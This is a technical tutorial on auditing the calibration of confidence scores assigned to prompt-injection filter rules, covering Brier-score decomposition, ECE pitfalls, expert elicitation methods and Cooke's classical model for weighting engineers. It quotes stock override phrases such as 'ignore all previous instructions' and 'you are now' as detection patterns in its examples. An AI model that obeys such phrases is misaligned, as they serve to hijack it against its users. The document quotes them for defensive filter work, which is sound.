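0.55 |
0.50 |
0.45 |
0.40 |- - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - -  overall rate
0.35 |
0.30 |
0.25 |                      B
0.20 |       C
0.15 |
     +----------------------------------------
      0.65 0.70 0.75 0.80 0.85 0.90 0.95 1.00
                    Stated score
```

The plot shows both parts of the score that depend on the rules. The reliability error is each point's squared vertical distance from the diagonal, averaged over all hits. The resolution is the same average for distances from the dashed line. Rule D lies on the diagonal, and the other three lie far below it.

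The diagram doesn't show how many hits each point is based on, so the auditor should write the number next to the point or draw its interval. Rule D's position is the least certain of the four. Its interval includes its stated score of 0.95 but also 0.80, so the audit hasn't confirmed the score.

### Limits of the figures

The 0.197 for observed precisions is slightly too good, because the auditor used the same hits to calculate the precisions and to test them. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that this is a general problem with scores calculated from a sample. On new hits from the same traffic, the observed precisions should score only about 0.002 worse. With 20 hits per rule, the difference would be about 0.016. With one hit per rule, every observed precision would be 0% or 100%, and their Brier score would be zero however well they predicted new hits.

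Brier scores are also hard to compare between filters. If only 2% of a filter's hits are real, stating 2% for every hit gives a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks far better than 0.197 even though it doesn't separate real hits from false ones. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only for the same set of cases. To adjust for difficulty, forecasters often use a skill score, which here is 1 − (Brier score / uncertainty). The stated scores have a skill of −0.74, and the observed precisions have a skill of 0.18. Such skill scores are generally not proper, although Gneiting and Raftery note that the benefit of gaming this one becomes negligible with many independent forecasts.

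Brier scores computed on hits may not be comparable even between two versions of the same filter, because they don't measure recall. If the engineers deleted rule B, the Brier score would improve from 0.418 to 0.337, but the filter could miss up to 50 attacks that it now catches. To compare versions, the auditor should either change only the confidence scores, or compute both Brier scores on the same sample of messages, with a stated probability for messages on which no rule fires.

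### How ECE can mislead

The expected calibration error (ECE) for the four rules is 0.442, the hit-weighted average of gaps of 30, 60, 50 and 0 points. Like the reliability error, it shows that the scores are badly off. In other filters, especially those with only a few distinct scores, ECE can be misleadingly low.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares averages within a group, so it can miss a badly scored pattern. In Microsoft's toolkit, the patterns for "ignore all previous instructions" and "you are now" both score 0.9. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first has 100 hits at the airline help desk, 99 of them real, and the second has 10 hits, all false. Together they have 99 real hits out of 110, or exactly 90%, which matches the 0.9 score even though the second pattern was wrong every time.

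| How the auditor groups the hits | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| By rule | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Grouping the hits by score produces a single point on the diagonal of the reliability diagram, so the filter appears perfectly calibrated. But one rule has never been right, which shows only when the hits are grouped by rule. The Brier score is the same under both groupings, but the second also shows that it could fall to 0.009 if each rule had its own correct score. The auditor should therefore check each rule separately, even when rules share a score.

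Bins can cause the same problem for rules with different scores, because a score that is too high and one that is too low can cancel out if they share a bin. Software for learned classifiers often sorts scores into ten equal bins before computing ECE. A score of 0.90 is on the edge of a bin, so it may be grouped with the 0.85s or the 0.95s, depending on the software. Hand-assigned scores usually take few enough values that the auditor doesn't need bins. Without bins, Murphy's three parts also add up exactly, whereas Siegert points out that binned forecasts usually leave a remainder.

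ECE also gives little weight to rare rules. If all 20 of rule D's hits had been false, the audit's ECE would have risen by only 0.037. A rule that seldom fires may target the most damaging attacks, so its score is worth reporting on its own line.

Small groups have the opposite problem, since chance alone produces gaps. If every rule in a filter scored 0.9, was right 90% of the time on average and had ten hits, the ECE by rule would still average about 0.07. An ECE of 0.07 with so few hits is therefore not evidence that the scores are miscalibrated.

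### Two rain forecasters

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, object to using scores like Brier's to judge experts. They argue that a proper score rewards honesty, which isn't the same as rewarding quality. They imagine two experts who each forecast the chance of rain for 1,000 days. Both use the same ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, giving each one on 100 days, and it rains on 500 days in both cases.

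Expert 1 is perfectly calibrated. It rains on 5 in 100 of the days given a 5% chance of rain, on 15 in 100 of those given 15%, and so on. For Expert 2, it rains on 1 day in 100 when the forecast is below 50%, and on 99 in 100 when it is above. So when Expert 2 forecasts 45%, rain is very unlikely, and at 55% it is almost certain.

Expert 2 gets the better Brier score, 0.18 against 0.34 on Nane and Cooke's doubled scale, and the better logarithmic score. On the scale used here, the Brier scores split as follows:

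| | Reliability error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.168 |
| Expert 2 | 0.078 | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.088 |

(Nane and Cooke also list a "resolution", but theirs is a penalty, equal to twice the uncertainty minus Murphy's resolution.)

Nane and Cooke add that if it rained on 17 and 83 days in 100 instead of 1 and 99, Expert 2 would have the same Brier score as Expert 1, although the two would still have very different strengths. In their other example, a person who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same score whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Likewise, a rule scored 0.5 always has a Brier score of 0.25, whether it is right half the time or every time. They conclude that what the numbers mean is difficult to explain to experts and decision makers.

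Expert 2 deserves the better score because Expert 2 separates wet days from dry ones far better. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice on 250 days with Expert 1 and on 10 days with Expert 2. Expert 2's forecasts lead to fewer errors of both kinds at every threshold between 5% and 95%, even if the user takes the numbers literally.

Savage made a similar point with a more extreme case, which Sono (2006) quotes in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a commentary on Savage's 1971 paper. An expert who always gives a tiny probability to what actually happens, and to nothing else, would be "as useful as one who is omniscient". Savage called this expert a "perfect fool", whose opinions nobody should adopt as they stand. The example also shows that resolution does not measure whether better rules get higher scores. In the four-rule audit, swapping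 the scores of C and D would leave the resolution at 0.043, although the filter would then rank its worst rule highest, so the order of the scores is worth checking too.

But Expert 2's miscalibration causes avoidable losses. Suppose an organiser loses 9 units by cancelling an event on a dry day and 1 unit by holding it in the rain, so cancelling makes sense only if the chance of rain is at least 90%. Over the 1,000 days, an organiser who follows Expert 1 loses 450 units. One who takes Expert 2 literally loses 410, because the event goes ahead on the days given 55% to 85% and it rains on nearly all of them. An organiser who knew how often it rained after each of Expert 2's forecasts would cancel on every day given more than 50% and lose 50. Learning this takes a record of past forecasts, which a user of a newly written rule doesn't have.

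Nane and Cooke are therefore right that the total alone isn't enough. An audit has to report both the reliability error and the resolution, which Murphy's formula already separates. If the reliability error is large but the resolution is high, the engineers should fit new numbers, as a later section explains. Low resolution is harder to fix. The engineers would have to write better rules, because no change to the numbers can separate hits that the rules don't distinguish.

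### Scores bunched near the overall rate

The reverse case, good calibration with little resolution, is easier to overlook because nothing in the numbers looks wrong. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) found a clear example in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. A small language model answered 10,705 questions, about 81% of them correctly, and they compared several ways of estimating whether an answer was right. They then asked what share of the answers could be released without human review under each method if 95% of the released answers had to be correct.

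| Method | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Released at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model states its own confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0% |
| The model judges its answer in a separate step | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.5% |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 62% |

The classifier has the worst ECE of the three, but it is the only one that saves reviewers much work. The model's stated confidence took only eight distinct values, most of them close to the overall rate, so it was roughly correct on average but seldom distinguished good answers from bad ones. After Alves and Vermeersch rescaled the classifier's scores, its ECE fell to 0.006 and its Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.09. Rescaling the stated confidence left its Brier score at 0.15.

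Scores can have low resolution even when they aren't bunched. A separate model built for such judgements also had an ECE of 0.07, with scores spread over a continuous range, but it could release only 0.2% of the answers at 95% accuracy. All these results come from one small model, almost entirely on questions whose answers are in a given passage, so the sizes of the gaps may be different for safety filters.

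An engineer told to reduce ECE could give all four rules in the audit a score of 0.402, the share of all hits that were correct. The ECE, grouped by score, would fall from 0.442 to zero, and the Brier score from 0.418 to 0.240. But the filter would then treat a hit from rule D, which is right 95% of the time, the same as one from rule C, which is right 20% of the time, so any threshold would block both or neither.

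## Asking engineers for better numbers

A new rule has no hits to label, and one that rarely fires may take months to collect enough. Until then, somebody has to judge how often the rule will be right. Psychologists have long tested such judgements by asking people questions with known answers. Most people are overconfident in these tests, but how much depends on the kind of question and how the researcher asks it.

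### How sure people are and how often they are right

In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and then state a probability, from 50% to 100%, that they chose correctly. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed this research in *Calibration of Probabilities*. In 16 experiments that two of them ran, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while the average stated probability ranged only from 65% to 86%. People lowered their probabilities too little for harder questions, so they were overconfident on hard questions and slightly underconfident on the easiest ones.

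If rule authors behave the same way, their scores will be least accurate for rules with low precision. An engineer who never assigns a score below 0.65, the lowest among LLMTrace's first 25 injection patterns, will overrate a rule whose matches are correct 3% of the time.

Other experiments ask people for ranges, such as a low and a high value for a country's population that they are 98% sure the true value lies between. Only 2% of the true values should then fall outside the ranges. When Alpert and Raiffa tried this with students at Harvard Business School in 1969, 46% fell outside. They showed other groups their results and urged them to widen their ranges, which reduced the misses from 39% to 23%.

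Knowing the subject helps less than people expect. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 43 IT professionals and 92 students for 90% ranges on questions about the IT industry and the students' university. The ranges contained the true value about 40% of the time. On questions that asked for a percentage, they contained it 44% of the time when people answered in their own field and 41% when they answered in the other group's. People's ranges were better centred in their own field but also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Another group of students predicted that the experts' ranges would contain the true value about 75% of the time.

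Professionals also do poorly on questions from their own work. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) looked at 33 professional studies and found that under a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning that the true values fell inside and outside their ranges about as often as they should, allowing for chance. Nane and Cooke analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies, which probably include many of those 33. The experts gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity, and far too many of the true values fell at the very bottom or top of their distributions.

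The experts in Nane and Cooke's study of ice sheets often made the same mistakes. Nane and Cooke recorded where each true value fell in each expert's distribution. The question explained 55% of the variation in this position, and the expert explained less than 2%. On one question, the true value was at about the 94th percentile on average across the 20 experts. An auditor who asks a second engineer from the same team may therefore get the same mistake.

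### Weather forecasters, and two objections

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. In the US Weather Bureau's data for 1967–68, the stated chance of rain in the next forecast period differed from the actual frequency by only 3 percentage points on average. Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for ranges that should miss the next day's high temperature 25% of the time, and in two experiments the ranges missed it 27% and 21% of the time. Murphy credited the rain results to the forecasters' years of practice with probabilities and to the forecasts being part of their real work.

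But not all forecasters did well. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this was a natural way to hedge, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet. In another study, about 30% of the outcomes fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2% of them.

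Some psychologists argue that the quiz experiments exaggerate overconfidence. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) attributes much of this overconfidence to the choice of questions. People answer from clues that usually work, but quiz writers like questions for which the clues fail. One example, from Lichtenstein and colleagues, is whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Someone who trusts a clue that works 80% of the time will look overconfident on a quiz full of such exceptions.

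An engineer keeps the patterns that seem precise and drops the rest, so the rules aren't a random sample of patterns, even though nobody sets the engineer trick questions. A pattern is more likely to end up in the filter if the engineer overestimates its precision. This would make scores too high even if the engineer's judgements were right on average across all the patterns considered.

Random error can also look like overconfidence. Suppose someone's 90% ranges have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. If their errors follow a bell curve, the narrow ranges contain the true value 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, so the average is 79% instead of 90%. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that such variation explains part of the effect, but the main cause was that the ranges were too narrow on average, sometimes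 only 40% of the necessary width. With the same bell curve, a 90% range that narrow would contain the true value about 49% of the time.

Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this kind of excessive certainty overprecision. The experiments with ranges give reason to expect that an engineer's "between 70% and 90%" is too narrow, but not that the engineer's best guess is too high, because the true precision could lie on either side. The better reason to expect scores to be too high is that, by Bayes' rule, high precision is hard to reach when attacks are rare.

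### What a rule author's work resembles

| | Weather forecaster | Author of a filter rule |
|---|---|---|
| States a probability | Every day | Once, when writing the rule |
| Learns the outcome | Within a day or so | Only if someone labels the hits |
| What counts as a hit | Rain in the gauge | Depends on the definition of an attack |
| Incentive | To overstate the chance of rain | To pick a score that passes the threshold |

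On most of these points, rule authors are closer to people answering a quiz without seeing the answers. Even rain needs a definition, though, and in forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, counting traces of less than 0.01 inches as rain or not substantially changed how well calibrated the forecasters seemed.

Feedback also matters in theory. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that people who learn every outcome before making their next judgement should always expect to be calibrated. Without feedback, that holds only if they regard the events as independent. A rule author's judgements are rarely independent, because one wrong belief about the traffic, such as how often customers paste in emails, affects many rules.

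But prompt feedback isn't always enough. Gruschke and Jørgensen, in *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, had five skilled student programmers estimate how long each of a series of small tasks would take. The students also stated how likely the actual time was to fall within three ranges around the estimate, and learned the result as soon as they finished the task. These are the averages:

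| Range around the estimate | Stated, first five tasks | Actual | Stated, last five tasks | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less to 10% more | 50% | 16% | 43% | 8% |
| 40% less to 50% more | 82% | 68% | 80% | 64% |
| Half to double | 96% | 92% | 96% | 88% |

The students were no better calibrated at the end than at the start, although three of the five improved somewhat. Those three explicitly compared their confidence with earlier results, while the other two mostly went by feeling. This is weak evidence, because there were only five students and the researchers identified the strategies partly from how the students adjusted their confidence. Some students also counted a near miss as a success. Across the two studies, most of the ten professionals and students who began overconfident stayed overconfident.

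Access to past data doesn't guarantee that people will use it. In a 1973 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 31 people forecast quantities such as the consumer price index with years of past values in front of them. On average, 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. For 11 of the 14 questions, using the lowest and highest past values as the range would have avoided every miss.

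Training on other subjects may not help much either. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found in *Training for calibration* that people improved with practice, but the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. An engineer would probably learn more from the measured precision of earlier rules than from a general-knowledge quiz. But few engineers have written enough rules to discover their own bias. In early simulations by two of the reviewers, someone who said 20% when the truth was 35%, and 80% when it was 70%, could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated after 100 questions.

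### An interview for one rule

An interview can at least make the engineer think about the base rate and the harmless messages. In this invented example, an engineer has written a pattern that matches "new instructions:" for the airline help desk and given it a score of 0.85. The help desk receives 100,000 messages a month. Someone who didn't write the rule asks the questions and writes down the answers.

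1. *Agree on what counts as a real hit, and on which traffic.* The interviewer also runs the pattern on any stored messages. If it matches 20 or more, people can label those, and the measured precision replaces the interview.
2. *Ask for the base rate.* "How many of the 100,000 messages are attacks?" The engineer says 100, from an earlier audit. The interviewer repeats this as "about three a day" to catch a slip in a large number.
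3. *Ask how the rule could misfire.* The engineer thinks of airline emails that customers paste in ("New instructions: go to gate B12"), notes from travel agents, and customers who are correcting a request. The engineer expects 12, 6 and 2 of these a month, or 20 false hits.
4. *Ask how many attacks will match.* The engineer says 10 of the 100. That makes 30 hits a month, a third of them real.
5. *Ask about the next 100 hits.* "What is the lowest number that could plausibly be real? The highest? Your best guess?" The engineer says 15, 60 and 35.
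6. *Ask how likely particular results are.* "How likely is it that the number will be between 15 and 60? How likely is it that more than half will be real?"
7. *Record the numbers, the reasons and the date.* The filter uses 0.35 until there are enough labelled hits to replace it.

The original 0.85 conflicts with the engineer's other answers. For 0.85 to be right, a rule with 10 real hits a month would have to make fewer than two false hits among the 99,900 harmless messages, but the engineer expects 20. If the engineer still thinks 0.85 is right after seeing this, the interviewer can ask which of the other numbers is wrong.

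In Step 5, engineers estimate a count because people may judge frequencies better than single cases. Gigerenzer (1991) argues in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that apparently stable errors, including overconfidence, can disappear once researchers distinguish between the two. An engineer may answer "Are you 85% sure of this rule?" by reporting a feeling, but somebody can later check the answer to "How many of the next 100 hits will be real?" against an actual count.

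The low and high values need separate questions. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports that Soll and Klayman found more overconfidence when they asked for a single 80% range than when they asked separately for a lower and an upper limit, each with 90% confidence.

Step 6 exists because people don't take "90% sure" literally. Jørgensen found in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* that software professionals tend to ignore the confidence level when they give a range. Naming a value and asking for its probability works better. In a 1975 experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 34% of true values fell outside people's 98% ranges when they supplied the values themselves, but only 5% did when the researchers named the values and people supplied the probabilities. Each group had at most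 nine people. In a dissertation, Haran tested a similar method, in which people divide 100% among intervals that cover every possible answer. The resulting ranges contained the true value significantly more often than ranges people gave when asked directly. For a rule, the intervals could be 0–20 real hits out of 100, 21–40 and so on.

It is less clear which value to ask for first. Starting with the low and high values is meant to stop people from fixing on a best guess and adding a little on either side. But Selvidge (1975) found fewer misses when people gave the middle of their distribution before the extremes (8%) than after (16%). Well-calibrated answers would have missed 2% of the time. An auditor should use the same order for every rule so that the answers are comparable.

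Some engineers will refuse to give a number, but they can give a grade, and the auditor can later measure how often each grade proves correct. W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, graded 1,951 weather predictions this way in 1906. Those marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. Until someone has measured the grades, the filter should show the grade and not an invented percentage.

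### Asking several engineers: Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

If a rule can do a lot of damage by misfiring, it is worth asking more than one person. Several published procedures for this differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other.

| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Anonymous written rounds | Private answers, discussion, private answers again | Private answers, then a group meeting |
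| Final number | From the last round, often close to a consensus | A formula combines the second answers | The group agrees on one distribution |
| Main cost | Several rounds, and misunderstandings are hard to clear up | A facilitator and two rounds | Training, a facilitator and a joint meeting |

In the Delphi method, a facilitator collects everyone's answers, sends the group a summary and asks again. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues review the evidence in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. The answers often move closer together over the rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate. Accuracy seems to improve only when experts see each other's reasons as well as their numbers. When engineers score a rule, "I said 30 because our own gate emails match" is much more useful to a colleague than "30".

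IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first answer alone, giving a low, a high and a best value for each probability. They then see everyone's answers, discuss the differences, and answer again in private. They don't have to agree, which reduces the influence of a dominant colleague. A later section covers the formulas for combining the second answers.

Hanea and colleagues used IDEA in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Over four years, 150 people answered at least one of 155 questions about politics, economics and war. Most participants had better Brier scores after the discussion than before it. People who commented more and shared more material also scored better, though keen participants may already have been better forecasters. No group answered twice without a discussion in between, so the improvement could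 have come from thinking about the questions again rather than from the discussion.

The participants also gave narrower ranges after the discussion. But people with narrow ranges weren't reliably more accurate or better calibrated than people with wide ones. An auditor therefore shouldn't prefer one engineer's number just because that engineer sounds more certain.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is designed to bring experts to agreement. The facilitator trains the experts with a practice question and asks about their evidence and any interest they have in the result. Each expert then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles (the values that divide the distribution into four equally likely parts). The facilitator shows the resulting curves, and the group discusses them. To help people become less attached to their own answers, the facilitator asks what a rational,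 impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This could suit a meeting that includes an engineer who wrote the rule and is proud of it.

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) tested SHELF in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten questions with known answers, first alone and then as a group. SHELF did best on two of three scores, ahead of a simple average and an average that gave more weight to experts who had done well on the other questions. The weighted average did best on the third, which measured how close the central estimate was to the truth.

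This test was small, and the group had already seen every question once, but it also shows how discussion can help. One specialist gave very different answers from the others on exactly the four questions that asked for a number of people out of 100,000 instead of a percentage. The specialists' views on these questions moved closer together in the meeting. Williams and colleagues suggest that the change of scale may have caused the difference. If so, a formula would have averaged the mistake into the result. The distributions from SHELF were also narrower than the averaged ones, which could mean that the group had learned something or had become overconfident.

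None of these tests involved filter rules, and none is strong enough to show that one procedure is best. For most rules, a short version of IDEA is a sensible compromise. Two or three engineers answer the interview questions separately, read each other's reasons for expecting false hits, discuss them, and then answer again privately. At least one of them should know the traffic from a different job, such as working on the help desk, because engineers with the same background may all overlook the same harmless messages. A full SHELF meeting makes sense for a rule that will block automatically and whose mistakes would have serious consequences.

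### Numbers from a language model

A coding assistant that drafts a rule may also give it a confidence score. The score looks the same as an engineer's, so the auditor should record its source and test it the same way.

Results from 2026 give little reason to trust such numbers untested. The confidence scores from RuleForge's language model and Hu's general-purpose models were off by more than ten percentage points on average. The small model that Alves and Vermeersch tested came closer, but mostly because its stated confidence hardly varied. If an assistant's scores also vary little, with nearly every rule getting about 0.8, they will be roughly right for a set of good rules and far too high for rules that are right 3% of the time. None of these studies tested how well a model can estimate how many of a rule's hits would be real in a particular stream of messages, so the accuracy of such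 estimates is unknown.

An auditor can ask the model the interview questions, including the description of the traffic and the base rate. Step 3 is probably the most useful. The model can write 50 harmless messages that might match, and the auditor can run the pattern on them to see which ones match. This can show how the rule misfires but not how often, because the model's examples aren't a sample of real traffic.

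The auditor should also ask the model for the count several times, in separate sessions and with different wording. If the answers range from 30 to 85 out of 100, the number depends too much on the wording to be useful. If they are all close to 85, the model is consistent but may still be wrong, like the ice-sheet experts who misjudged the same question in the same direction. The engineer should finish the interview before seeing the model's number, since it is hard to answer independently after reading "0.85".

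The first labelled hits can then settle large disagreements. Suppose an assistant had proposed the 0.85 in the example, and the engineer's interview gave 0.35. At 30 hits a month, the first ten arrive in about ten days, and suppose three of them are real. If the rule's precision were 85%, the chance of three or fewer real hits would be about one in 7,000, so the assistant's score is clearly wrong. If it were 35%, the chance would be about one in two. The 95% interval for three out of ten is 11% to 60%, so the engineer's number is plausible but unconfirmed.

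## Testing and weighting experts with questions whose answers are known

Nobody can check an engineer's estimate for a new rule until the rule has fired, but an auditor can test the same engineer on older rules whose precision is already known. Questions like these, whose answers the analyst knows and the expert doesn't, are called seed questions. The best-known method for using them is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. It scores each expert on the seed questions and gives the better scorers more weight on the questions whose answers are unknown. The name comes from classical hypothesis testing, because the model treats each expert as a hypothesis to test.

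### Three values for each question

One seed question might be "Of 1,000 hits of this older rule in March, how many were real?" An expert answers with three numbers, such as 150, 350 and 600. Here 150 is the 5% value, meaning the expert sees a 5% chance that the true number is 150 or lower. The 50% value is 350, which the expert considers as likely to be too high as too low. The 95% value is 600, which leaves a 5% chance of a higher number.

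These three values divide the scale into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If 280 of the hits were real, the answer falls in the second interval. An answer equal to one of the values counts in the interval below it.

### The calibration score

Over many seeds, a well-calibrated expert's intervals should catch about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers. The calibration score measures how well the actual shares fit. Write *s*₁ to *s*₄ for the shares of answers in the four intervals, and calculate the mismatch

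*D* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)

An interval that contained none of the true answers contributes zero. With *n* seeds, the test statistic is 2*nD*. If the expert is well calibrated and the seeds are independent, this statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that such an expert would get a statistic at least this large, and a higher score is better.

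Suppose an expert's intervals catch 0, 5, 5 and 0 of ten answers. Then *D* is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.105, and the statistic is 20 times that, or 2.11. A well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 55% of the time, so the score is 0.55. Here are four possible results with ten seeds:

| Answers in the four intervals | *D* | 2*nD* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
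| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.105 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.149 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.751 | 15.01 | 0.002 |

In Python, SciPy's `power_divergence([0,5,5,0], [0.5,4.5,4.5,0.5], lambda_="log-likelihood")` gives both the statistic and the score.

The ranges given by the expert in the last row missed six of the ten answers, when one miss was expected. The expert in the second row missed none but scores lower than the expert in the first row, because ranges that catch every answer are slightly too wide. The highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, because a perfect match would require 5% of the ten answers, which is half an answer.

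Small differences between good calibration scores mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two experts who gave the same 5% and 95% values for all ten seed questions and differed in only four of their 50% values. One expert's four values exactly matched the true answers, which were therefore counted as falling below the median, and that expert scored 0.39 while the other scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good calibration. But the model's weights are proportional to the score, so the expert with the four exact values would get roughly half the other's weight.

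### The information score

An engineer who gave the same wide range for every rule could be well calibrated without helping anyone tell good rules from bad ones. The model therefore also rewards experts for committing themselves. It compares each answer with one that spreads the probability evenly over the whole scale. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the shares of the scale that the four intervals cover, the information score for one question is

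0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄)

The expert's overall information score is the average over all the seeds. For a count out of 1,000, the scale runs from 0 to 1,000, and some typical answers score as follows:

| 5%, 50% and 95% values | Information score |
|---|---|
| 50, 500, 950 | 0 |
| 300, 500, 700 | 0.55 |
| 400, 500, 600 | 1.15 |
| 150, 170, 750 | 1.15 |

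Halving the range from 400 to 200 hits roughly doubles the score. The last answer has a wide range but puts 45% of the probability between 150 and 170, so it is as informative as the third. For quantities without natural limits, the scale runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, extended if necessary to include the right answer, plus 10% at each end, so one expert's extreme answer can change everybody's information score.

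### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off, in which case the expert gets no weight. Take three invented engineers who have answered ten seeds, and a cut-off of 0.05:

| Engineer | Answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight without cut-off | Weight with cut-off |
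|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.303 | 45% | 46% |
| Ben | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.40 | 0.003 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Chloe | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.361 | 54% | 54% |

Ben gave the narrowest ranges but would get almost no weight even without the cut-off. Calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores ran only from 0.25 to 3.81 among the 322 experts whose scores Hanea and Nane plotted. So information scores matter mainly when experts are about equally well calibrated, as Ana and Chloe are. Chloe's ranges missed three answers, but they were about half as wide as Ana's, so Chloe gets more weight.

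The combined answer is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Suppose Ana has a weight of 0.46 and Chloe has a weight of 0.54. If Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that more than half of a new rule's hits will be real, and Chloe thinks there is a 60% chance, the combined chance is 0.46 × 20% + 0.54 × 60%, or about 42%.

The auditor can fix the cut-off in advance or have the model calculate it. The model tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, scores the resulting combined answers on the seeds as if they came from another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the combination the highest product. With the highest possible cut-off, only the best-calibrated expert remains. In a common variant called item weights, an expert's weight varies by question and is higher where the expert gives a narrower range.

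### Seed questions for rule authors

Seeds should resemble the questions that the auditor really wants answered. Hanea and Nane prefer seeds from the same subject to seeds from a neighbouring one, and answers that become known after the interview to answers that somebody already has. For the authors of filter rules at the airline help desk, that gives four kinds of question:

| | Answer not yet known | Answer already known |
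|---|---|---|
| Same traffic | "Of the first 200 hits of this rule next month, how many will be real?" (best) | "Of 1,000 hits of this older rule in March, how many were real?" (good) |
| Other traffic | The same question about next month's hits at a hotel chain's help desk (good) | A question about a published test of similar rules (last resort) |

Real studies use seed questions of much the same form. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a study of food-borne illness with 48 experts. The question was how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200.

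A fair seed question has a definite answer, so the auditor should ask only about hits that people have labelled, and should show the engineer the definition of a real case that the labellers used. If labellers checked 100 of the 1,000 hits in March and found 30 real, the number of real hits among all 1,000 could be from about 220 to 400, and the auditor often couldn't tell which of the engineer's intervals contained it. The auditor should therefore ask, "Of the 100 hits that we labelled, how many were real?"

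The number of hits shouldn't be too small either. If a question concerns only ten hits and the engineer's best guess is one, zero is the only lower whole number available for the 5% value. An engineer may also want to give 1,000 out of 1,000 as the 95% value for a very precise rule. The interviewer should ask for a slightly lower number, because no answer can fall above 1,000.

Fairness also depends on how the auditor picks the rules. Choosing rules whose precision surprised everybody turns the test into a set of trick questions. Drawing at random from the list of labelled rules avoids this. The sample should include both precise and imprecise rules, since an engineer who always answers "about 20%" would do well on a set of imprecise ones.

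A relevant seed calls for the same kind of judgement as the real question. The engineer should read the pattern, think about the traffic and estimate a count, in the same format as for the new rule. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A quiz about security standards would therefore be a poor test of how well someone estimates precision. The auditor could ask for plain probabilities, such as an engineer's 0.85, but the version of the model that handles them needs many more seeds, and researchers have rarely used it.

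An engineer who struggles to name a 5% value can instead divide 100% among fixed intervals, as in the interview for a new rule. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) recommends this format for fractions because people find it easier. The auditor can then read the three values off the resulting distribution.

Finally, the engineer mustn't know the answer or be able to look it up. This excludes rules the engineer wrote and later checked, rules from an audit report the team has read, and anything on a dashboard the engineer can open during the test. If the answers already exist, the interviewer should be present, in person or by video, but questions about next month's hits can be sent as a form. Anyone who helped choose the seeds can't be tested on them.

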